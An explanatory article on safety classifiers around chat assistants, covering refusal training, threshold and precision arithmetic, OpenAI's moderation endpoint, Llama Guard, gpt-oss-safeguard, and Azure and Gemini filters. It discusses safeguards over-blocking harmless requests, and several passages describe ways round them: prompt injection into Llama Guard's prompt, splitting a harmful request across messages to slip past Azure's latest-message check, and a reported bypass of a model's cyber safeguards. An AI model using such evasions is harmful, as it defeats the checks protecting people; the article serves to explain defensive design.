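# Input and output safety classifiers around frontier chat models

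## What is a safety classifier, and how does it differ from refusal training?

A safety classifier is an AI system trained to judge whether a text or an image falls under a policy on harmful content. The developers of large chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run these classifiers alongside the model that writes the answers. Some check the user's messages and others check the model's answers. When a classifier flags something, the system can withhold the answer, stop it partway through or send the request to a different model. The technique comes from content moderation on websites and social networks, where filters have long sorted posts by how likely they are to break the rules.

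The chat model also has its own safeguard, refusal training, in which its developer trains it to decline some requests. The model then writes the refusal itself, as it writes any other response. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, calls a block by the surrounding system a "system-level refusal" and a refusal written by the model a "model-level refusal". Users may not notice the difference, since they don't get help either way, but the two safeguards make different mistakes, and developers have to fix them in different ways.

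### The path of a request

Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix is a sensible safety question, but it shares most of its vocabulary with a request for instructions on making toxic gas at home.

The input classifier first scores the message, typically from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to fall under the policy. The simplest design blocks any message that scores above a single threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tests a classifier called Jev, adds a middle band. The system rejects messages that score above the upper threshold before they reach the chat model. It lets through messages in the middle band, where the question about cleaners could plausibly fall, but Jev then checks the answer too.

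The chat model then either declines or answers. Most assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier has to check the text before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that produces a new score after every token (a word or a fragment of a word). Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, and the text stops as soon as a score passes the threshold. Some answers seem harmless alone but are harmful in light of the question, for instance when the user has told the model to use code words for chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

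Developers decide separately what happens when a classifier fires. The bluntest option is to block the answer. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic instead sends requests that trigger the biology classifier to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the chat model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text for a separate check, then resumes or ends the response. OpenAI may also send accounts that exceed certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and some of them to a human one.

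Leaving fallbacks and pauses aside, a prompt can end in four ways: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* counts these outcomes separately. Without the classifier, the chat model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%). With input filtering, it answered 17 (2.4%). Jev blocked 698 of the 720 before they reached the model, which left the model few to refuse. It also blocked 24 harmless prompts from a set of questions worded to sound dangerous. A chat model that answers nearly three quarters of harmful prompts has had little effective refusal training. A better-trained model would have refused more of them itself, so adding the classifier would have prevented fewer answers.

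### How refusal training works

In its basic form, refusal training teaches a model to imitate example responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training the model on a mixture of ordinary prompts paired with good answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the wanted response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This objective treats refusals like any other text, and they become likely after certain kinds of prompt. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper notes that refusal pairs making up about 5% of the data are often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. That figure is for toxic prompts in general, and jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round the safeguards, are a harder test.

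OpenAI has since moved away from training models to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used in GPT-5, that rewards the model for being helpful and penalizes it in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content in its answer. The model can learn to answer a borderline question in part, explaining the general idea but leaving out the steps someone could act on. A classifier that can only pass or stop a text can't produce a partial answer like this.

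The drawback of refusal training is that it stores refusals in the same weights as the model's other knowledge, such as chemistry and French. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three different methods to train refusals into three open models of eight to nine billion parameters, then examined how each model computed them. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected through small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. These are small models, and the result may not carry over to frontier ones, but allowing small, targeted corrections is more or less the purpose of a classifier.

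### What changes when the safeguard sits outside the model

A safety classifier has its own weights, so its developer can replace it without changing the chat model. Some newer classifiers are less separate because they use the chat model's internal activations as input. The first stage of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built is a linear probe, little more than a weighted sum of those activations. The probe has its own parameters, but they fit only the model it guards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise reports that activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one.

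A classifier also enforces a narrower set of rules than refusal training, which combines the developer's safety policy with everything else that makes a good answer. Sharma and colleagues call their classifier's list of rules a constitution. Its chemical-weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The developer generates training examples from such rules, which are then fixed until the next round of training. An exception is gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model (a safety classifier that is itself a language model) that takes the written policy as part of its input and reasons from it each time, so its user can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI found that this approach can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples.

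A classifier also produces a score, so developers can immediately change what the system blocks by moving the threshold. Ordinary refusal training provides no such number to adjust, since a chat model produces words. The newest systems blur this difference too. OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into GPT-6 Astra and switches it on for accounts it considers risky. However, OpenAI had to train that extra setting in beforehand, while a classifier's threshold can be set anywhere on the scale.

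When moving the threshold is not enough, developers can retrain a classifier fairly quickly. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. By August, Anthropic had also loosened its biology classifier by rewriting the biology constitution and retraining the classifier on it, which Anthropic says reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Both changes were made to the classifiers and left the chat model's job unchanged.

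### Threshold, recall, precision and the problem of rare harm

Wherever a developer puts the threshold, some errors remain. A low threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. Three measures describe the result:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.
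- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

"Harmful" here means "covered by the policy". In writing about its later model Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question may therefore count as correct, if the policy covers that kind of work. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls blocks within that margin false positives, even though they are deliberate.

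A developer may choose a classifier's threshold based on how many blocks it can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for several of their test systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then measured how well each system withstood attack at that setting.

Now suppose that an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests and that 100 of them are harmful. That share is an assumption made for illustration. The classifier catches 95 of the 100, a recall of 95%. If its false-positive rate is 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of the 595 or so blocked requests, then, only 95 deserved it, and precision is about 16%. With a false-positive rate of 0.38% the classifier wrongly blocks about 3,800 requests, and precision falls to about 2.4%, or forty harmless requests blocked for every harmful one. (Both percentages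 echo figures in Cunningham and colleagues, where they describe refusals of production traffic and are not measured false-positive rates.)

A classifier with an error rate far below one percent is thus wrong most of the times it fires. The reason lies in the traffic. Precision depends on how common harm is:

precision = (recall × harmful share) ÷ (recall × harmful share + false-positive rate × harmless share)

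When the harmful share is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If one in ten requests were harmful, as might be the case in a test set, the same two classifiers would look excellent.

| Harmful share (assumed) | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |
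| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | about 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.05% | 95,000 | 450 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.38% | 95,000 | 3,420 | 96.5% |

Precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use unless the benchmark has the same proportion of harmful requests as real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095% for half of the requests it flags to be harmful.

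The assumed share of one in 10,000 is close to an estimate from OpenAI. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. That figure counts the model's answers and covers a single policy, and requests for help with weapons are presumably rarer still. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, for the same arithmetical reason as in the example. The example's 95% recall is towards the generous end, since OpenAI's monitors reached 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, though on test sets that it deliberately made difficult.

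A classifier with low precision can still be worth using. Five hundred wrong blocks in a million requests is one in 2,000, and many people would accept that if the 95 correct blocks concern nerve agents. Biologists might be less willing to, since the wrong blocks fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden topics. The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what the flag triggers. For the user, an answer from a weaker model is better than no answer, and a suspended account is much worse than either. A flag can also trigger only a further check. Anthropic screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one, so the first classifier can have a high false-positive rate without users noticing.

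### Why developers use both layers

Although classifiers are easy to adjust, none of the large developers relies on them alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers and offline detection as layers of one system, and Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, which it calls "defense in depth".

Combining refusal training with a classifier helps only to the extent that the two fail on different attempts. If refusal training fails against 10% of harmful attempts, the classifier misses 5%, and the failures are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If every attempt that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 5% succeed and the refusals add nothing. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Full independence is unrealistic because attackers will look for prompts that beat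 both, but the gain can still be large. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an automated test in which Claude alone blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts and Claude with classifiers blocked over 95%.

Using both also increases false positives, because either the classifiers or the model's own training can block a harmless request. OpenAI concedes that its extra checks can sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

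Who makes these trade-offs depends on the kind of system. Scoring tools, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Meta's Llama Guard, return a judgement, and the deployer (the company or person building a product on the model) decides what to do with it. Platform filters, like those on Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini, come with settings the platform has chosen. The developer of the chat model controls the threshold for classifiers against severe misuse, which cover a few subjects such as biological weapons and hacking.

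## How do OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard score a message?

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that takes text or an image and returns a score for each kind of harm on OpenAI's list. Deployers can download Meta's Llama Guard model, run it themselves, and rewrite the list of harms it checks for. Neither blocks anything itself, so the deployer's software has to act on the result.

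### How OpenAI built its classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind the endpoint. Its taxonomy has five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also has three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The taxonomy also lists content not to flag, such as sex education or a hateful remark that someone quotes to comment on it.

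Annotators then labelled texts according to these definitions. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false alarms, and ten that the classifier rated above 50%, to find harm the annotators had missed. Simple agreement between auditor and annotator would have been a poor test because nearly all the texts were harmless. An annotator who marked everything as harmless would have agreed with the auditor almost every time.

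Harmful texts were also hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and the team picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team added the newly labelled texts to the training data and repeated the cycle. In an experiment with batches of about 2,000 texts, about 62 texts per batch (3.09%) were hateful when chosen this way, compared with about three (0.17%) when chosen at random.

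The team had a language model write examples for categories that remained too rare, and also used synthetic text to correct particular mistakes. For example, an early version of the classifier rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. Only the sentences about people count as hateful, so the classifier has to learn that neither the group nor the insult is enough by itself.

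The classifier was a modified version of a small GPT model. A GPT model's final layer normally gives a probability to every possible next token. Markov and colleagues replaced that layer with eight small networks, each of which produces a single score for one category. A text can therefore score high in several categories at once, or in none.

### What the rise from 0.417 to 0.551 means

OpenAI reports that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the classifier's result on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, which shows how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. One common way to calculate it is to sort the test texts by score and move the threshold down from the top, noting the precision each time the threshold reaches another harmful text. The AUPRC is the average of those precisions:

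AUPRC ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of harmful texts, and P₂, for example, is the precision when the threshold is just low enough to flag the second of them. Suppose a test set has ten texts, and the classifier ranks the only two hateful ones first and fourth. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first hateful text and 2 out of 4 at the second, so the AUPRC is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gets 1. On a large test set, random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful texts, so 0.5 is excellent if one text in a thousand is harmful but no better than chance if half are.

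The figures of 0.417 and 0.551 can be compared because they come from the same sample of OpenAI's traffic. But labelled texts from real traffic helped much more than synthetic ones. When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 real texts, the result for hate rose to 0.843. For self-harm, the synthetic examples raised the result only from 0.063 to 0.086, while the real ones raised it to 0.621. The synthetic examples made the result for graphic violence worse, as did a large volume of uncurated synthetic text in a further experiment. However, the generators of 2022 were much weaker than today's, and Anthropic now trains its constitutional classifiers on generated examples.

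AUPRC summarizes a classifier's precision and recall across all thresholds. It is useful for comparing classifiers, but a deployer cannot use it to work out how many harmless messages a given threshold will block.

### The endpoint today

The current model, omni-moderation, dates from September 2024. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, and it beat its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It accepts text and images but not audio. It adds two categories to the 2022 taxonomy, for advice on violent and nonviolent lawbreaking. The AUPRC figures below are from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). They come from text-only tests dating from the model's release.

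| Category | Checks images? | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | no | 0.832 |
| Harassment, threatening | no | 0.637 |
| Hate | no | 0.790 |
| Hate, threatening | no | 0.711 |
| Illicit | no | 0.747 |
| Illicit, violent | no | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | yes | 0.841 |
| Self-harm, intent | yes | 0.826 |
| Self-harm, instructions | yes | 0.673 |
| Sexual | yes | 0.950 |
| Sexual, minors | no | 0.872 |
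| Violence | yes | 0.875 |
| Violence, graphic | yes | 0.822 |

Every subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its main category. This may be partly because the subcategories are rarer, which lowers AUPRC even if the classifier is equally good at detecting them. OpenAI links to the public test set released with the 2022 paper, though it must have added labels for the illicit categories. If the rest of the set is unchanged, the new model is much better than the 2022 one on violence (0.875 against 0.737) and harassment (0.832 against 0.619) but no better on hate (0.790 against 0.797).

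For each category, the endpoint returns a score from 0 to 1 and a true-or-false flag. The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, and the flag shows whether the score passed a cut-off that OpenAI chose. The endpoint also returns one overall flag. The cut-off for a category can be below 0.5. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user posted the scores of an image that the endpoint had flagged for violence at 0.35.

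A deployer can follow the flags or set its own thresholds on the scores. A site for war historians might tolerate a violence score of 0.8 but act on a score of 0.1 for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that rules built on the scores may then need recalibrating. A score of 0 can also mean that the model did not check a category, as happens in all seven text-only categories when an image is sent without text.

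Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, deployers have also been able to request moderation scores with a generated answer, one result for the input and another for the output. The chat model writes its answer regardless of the scores, and if the deployer streams the answer to the user, the scores arrive only after the last word. A deployer who wants to withhold harmful answers therefore has to wait for the whole text, whereas Anthropic's output classifiers can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content, so a flag on an output doesn't show that the chat model did anything wrong.

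### Llama Guard puts the policy in the prompt

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) set out to build a classifier whose rules a deployer could change, and which would treat judging a user's question and judging an assistant's answer as separate tasks. They trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an ordinary language model, to answer one kind of prompt. The prompt states whether to check the user's messages or the assistant's, lists and describes the categories of harm, and includes the conversation. It ends with instructions to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to add the codes of the violated categories on a new line.

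In one example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the category for criminal planning. Llama Guard checks an answer together with the question that prompted it, which makes it an exchange classifier.

Although Llama Guard replies in words, a deployer can still get a number from it, using the probabilities that it gives to possible next tokens. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for this model, so the score is:

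score = P(first token is "unsafe", given the policy and the conversation)

A deployer can set a threshold anywhere on this score, but many probably never see it. For example, Mozilla.ai's open-source wrapper for guard models passes on the verdict and the category codes, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*. If the model always writes the more likely word, using the verdict is equivalent to setting a threshold of about 0.5.

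Llama Guard was trained on a small dataset, about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The full set had only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the policy in some examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to follow the policy in its prompt rather than memorize one list of categories.

Llama Guard did far better than OpenAI's endpoint of the time on Meta's own prompts, with an AUPRC of 0.945 against 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, the endpoint was slightly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847. Each classifier had an advantage on its own developer's definitions. For instance, the endpoint had no category for weapons and scored 0.035 on Meta's weapons prompts. The fairest comparison is ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that neither developer had trained on, where Llama Guard led 0.626 to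 0.588. Deployers can also adapt Llama Guard without retraining it. Adding two to four examples per category to its prompt raised its score on OpenAI's test set to 0.872, above the endpoint's.

Llama Guard's prompt contains both its instructions and the text it classifies, so an attacker can include instructions of their own in that text. Inan and colleagues warn that such prompt injection could change or bypass its verdicts.

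### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta has kept this basic design but changed the underlying model. Llama Guard 2 has eight billion parameters and is based on Llama 3, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. LLM Reference's *Llama Guard Models by AI at Meta* dates the main version of Llama Guard 3 to July 2024, and dates a small version and one that reads images to September 2024. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists eight supported languages, whereas the first Llama Guard was trained almost entirely on English.

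Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, is the newest. It has 12 billion parameters, reads text and several images together, and covers 14 categories. Some of these are unusual for a safety classifier, such as defamation, intellectual property and "specialized advice" on medicine, law or money. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces Meta's model card, including results from Meta's in-house tests of output filtering:

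| Content | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 points |

F1, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For English text, the figures imply a precision of roughly 55%, so a little under half of what Llama Guard 4 flagged was harmless. This calculation is rough because Meta averaged the results over 13 categories. In the other languages and on single images, Llama Guard 4 missed more than half of the harmful content.

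These are weak results for a filter meant to run on every message. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% would mean 69 correct flags and about 110,000 wrong ones. Everyday traffic presumably contains fewer borderline cases than Meta's test set, so there would be fewer wrong flags in practice. A deployer could also reduce them by raising the threshold, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests. Some categories also lower the average. Meta says that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require up-to-date factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems where those categories matter. The endpoint's AUPRC figures can't be compared with these numbers because they come from different test sets and don't depend on a threshold.

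In some of Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard, filtering inputs prevented more violations than filtering outputs but also led to more refusals. An input filter blocks a harmful prompt even when the chat model would have answered it safely.

### Guard models that reason about a policy

Most safety classifiers enforce a policy without being given its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they infer it from what the examples labelled harmful have in common. Llama Guard is given a list of categories, but it was trained on examples labelled under Meta's definitions and classifies a message without first reasoning in text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does reason in text, using the deployer's own policy, which need not concern safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating.

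OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. It then released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test with several policies at once, against 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. An answer counted only if it was right under every policy, which lowers the scores. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, the two sizes tied with an F1 of 82.9%.

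Safety reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small classifiers like those behind the moderation endpoint, set to catch nearly everything relevant, and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. *RealGuard* (2026) describes guard models that reason in their internal activations instead of in writing. They decide in 27 to 57 milliseconds, around 13 to 16 times faster than GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning.

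The written reasoning lets a deployer see why the model flagged something, and so which line of the policy to fix. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content, even rules that do not appear in the policy.

### One message through both systems

Suppose a user asks a general chat assistant, "How do I get into my ex-husband's phone? He's hiding money from me." The assistant explains that breaking into the phone could be a crime, and that a lawyer can ask the court to make the ex-husband disclose his accounts. The scores below are invented. A cautious deployer uses a threshold of 0.4, and a permissive one uses 0.7.

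The endpoint scores the question in all 13 categories. Most scores are near zero, but "illicit" gets 0.55. Llama Guard 4 receives the question with its own list of categories and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.82. It then outputs "unsafe" and the code for non-violent crimes, a category that includes hacking.

| Text checked | System | Highest score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
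| Question | OpenAI's endpoint | 0.55 (illicit) | stop | pass |
| Question | Llama Guard 4 | 0.82 (non-violent crimes) | stop | stop |
| Answer | OpenAI's endpoint | 0.12 (illicit) | pass | pass |
| Answer | Llama Guard 4, full policy | 0.58 (specialized advice) | stop | pass |
| Answer | Llama Guard 4, without "specialized advice" | 0.05 | pass | pass |

The permissive deployer allows the question when using the endpoint but blocks it when using Llama Guard. A score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in both systems, so this difference doesn't show that Llama Guard is stricter in general. A deployer that switches between them has to choose its thresholds again, ideally by testing them on its own traffic.

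The answer is harmless, but it contains legal advice, which Llama Guard's default policy treats as a violation. At a score of 0.58, Llama Guard outputs "unsafe", so a deployer who reads only the verdict would block the answer. Applying a threshold of 0.7 to the score would let it through, but a better fix is to delete "specialized advice" from the policy in the prompt. The categories in OpenAI's endpoint are fixed, so its users can ignore a category but can't redefine one. If the deployer has already blocked the question, neither system's score for the answer matters.

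A deployer using gpt-oss-safeguard would first write a rule, which might prohibit help with accessing someone else's device without permission but allow help with legal ways to find hidden assets. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests several guard models, put the policy in the message reserved for the developer's instructions, and the question and answer in the user's message. The model would probably generate reasoning that the user wants access to another person's phone, then classify the question as breaking the rule and the answer as allowed. Because it outputs a classification rather than a score between 0 and 1, a deployer who finds it too strict would rewrite the rule instead of moving a threshold.

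## What do Azure and Gemini filters block by default, and who can change that?

Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini services have built-in safety classifiers. The platform blocks content itself, so the deployer doesn't have to call the classifiers or act on their scores. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where companies can use models from OpenAI and others. Its default filter blocks content of medium or high severity in four categories. Google once had a comparable default, but on current Gemini models the adjustable filters are off until a deployer turns them on. Only a few protections, such as the one against child sexual abuse material, are always active.

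### What Azure blocks

Azure rates each prompt and each answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale of safe, low, medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default is to block medium and high ratings in all four categories, for prompts and answers alike. For violence in text, Microsoft defines the levels roughly as follows:

| Severity | Typical content | Default |
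|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmless uses of violent words, such as "You are the bomb!" | pass |
| Low | Violent scenes in games or novels that don't glorify violence | pass |
| Medium | Moderately graphic violence, threats, instructions for hurting someone | block |
| High | Terrorist propaganda, plans for an attack | block |

Some of the definitions overlap. Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium severity even when they don't endorse genocide, which would block many history lessons. But it also rates violence-related terms in history and education as safe, so the maker of a history app would have to test how the classifier treats its lessons. In the self-harm category, Microsoft's example of low severity is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default filter lets that message through, so the chat model can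 respond with support. But the medium definition also includes "personal experiences" of self-harm, so the filter could block a similar message and return an error.

Each threshold is named for the lowest severity it blocks, so low is the strictest setting. Microsoft wrongly calls high the "most restrictive" setting in some of its documentation.

Azure also has optional detectors that give a yes-or-no result instead of a severity. The detectors for jailbreaks, for answers that reproduce known text such as song lyrics, and for answers that reproduce public code are on by default. Those for personal information, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and claims that the source documents don't support are off. Deployers can change these settings without approval, but they may lose legal protection if they do. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, the company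 defends Azure OpenAI customers against some copyright claims over generated content only if they have the required safeguards in place.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter covers the models that Microsoft sells directly through Azure, except audio models such as Whisper. Microsoft lists a default threshold of medium for image generation on its Azure OpenAI service, but a stricter default of low for image models in its wider catalogue. Microsoft has trained and tested the text filter in only eight languages.

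Some harmful content can get through whatever the threshold. Microsoft checks only the latest user message for the four harms, so a user could split a harmful request across several messages that each seem harmless. Its check on the model's answer may still catch the result. If the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without filtering and adds an error note, which the deployer's software has to look for.

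### Who can loosen Azure's filter

Every Azure customer can set the threshold to low, medium or high for each category, with different values for prompts and answers. Within a company, this requires an administrator role. The administrator can't edit Microsoft's default configuration but can create a replacement and assign it to a model. Software can also select a configuration for a single request, so a game studio could use a looser filter for writing stories than for customer support. An AI agent can have its own configuration, which Microsoft says fully overrides the model's, even if the model's is stricter.

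Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off, fully or partly. They also need it to use annotate-only mode, in which Azure reports its ratings but blocks nothing, much like OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Microsoft considers applications only from "managed" customers, meaning those with a Microsoft account team, and from members of eligible programmes. Microsoft says that no one can currently become a managed customer.

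*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a thread on Microsoft's support site, describes a startup that processes sensitive material and had already set its filters to block only high-severity content. Azure still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing severe, even after the startup removed every passage that someone might misread. Microsoft then rejected the startup's application to modify the filter, giving "Unmanaged" as the reason. The prompt isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the block was a mistake, but the rejection follows from Microsoft's published rule. Most customers can't make the filter more lenient than blocking only high-severity content. Customers who are approved to modify it still face the chat model's own refusals.

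A probability setting might have helped Bell by letting a deployer block content only when the classifier is fairly sure. Azure's standard ratings don't include a probability. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists what a deployer receives for each of the four harms: the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked the content.

### Showing text before checking it

By default, Azure splits a streamed answer into chunks and checks each one before releasing it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an alternative, the asynchronous filter, which sends each token to the user immediately and checks the text in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the answer, and Microsoft guarantees that the violation signal arrives within about 1,000 characters (around 170 words) of the offending text. The deployer's software can then delete the text from the screen, but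 the user may already have read or copied it.

Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools, where speed matters more. Microsoft estimates that its filters add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check content. Any customer can choose the asynchronous filter, so a startup that can't get permission to disable filtering can still show its users text that Azure hasn't checked yet.

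### Probability and severity in Gemini's filters

Google's four main adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The Gemini API, Google's direct service for developers, now has a fifth for jailbreaks, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The API rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, but does not rate how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," though many people would find the second more severe. A filter based on probability alone could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

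Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, rates both. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that the default method blocks an answer if either rating reaches the threshold. This amounts to comparing the threshold with the higher of the two:

block if max(probability level, severity level) ≥ threshold

At a given threshold, then, adding severity can only increase the number of blocks. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives two examples where the ratings differ. Friendly insults can have a high probability and low severity, and medical or historical discussions that mention violence can have a low probability and high severity. Both are usually harmless, but this rule would block them even at the most lenient active threshold, which blocks only high ratings. A rule that required both ratings to be high would let them through, but Google Cloud doesn't offer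 one. Its other method uses probability alone.

### From medium to off

In July 2024, Google said the Gemini API by default blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe in any of four categories. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off by default. Google attributes this to "the model's inherent safety" and says the model's default behaviour covers most uses.

The filters are now off by default for nearly every Gemini model that developers can still use. Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on the Gemini API in June 2026, and in September it limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. Newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, start with the filters off. On Google Cloud, the filters are also off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, though one part of Google's instructions still lists the default as medium, apparently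 left over from older models.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* acknowledges that the filters may occasionally block harmless content, and Google's sample code includes a likely example. The code sets the filters to their strictest level, instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible, and requests five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. Google shows the filter blocking the answer as harassment, a category meant for abuse of another individual. A deployer who never chose that filter might struggle to work out why the answer was missing.

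But Google also describes the adjustable filters as independent of the model and therefore robust against jailbreaks. It recommends the default settings for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", and warns that motivated attackers may still get past them. Developers of a public chatbot should expect malicious input. With the filters off, protection against hate speech and harassment depends largely on refusal training. *Safety settings* gives no figures to show that Gemini's training makes up for the missing filters. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse, and Microsoft still filters them by default, so good training alone doesn't show that the filters can be left off.

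### What stays on, and where Google's two services differ

Some of Google's protections cannot be turned off. These include what Google lists as built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers. Google does not specify whether the built-in protections against weapons and cyberattacks are classifiers, refusal training or both. Microsoft defines child sexual abuse material as high severity, so all three of Azure's thresholds block it.

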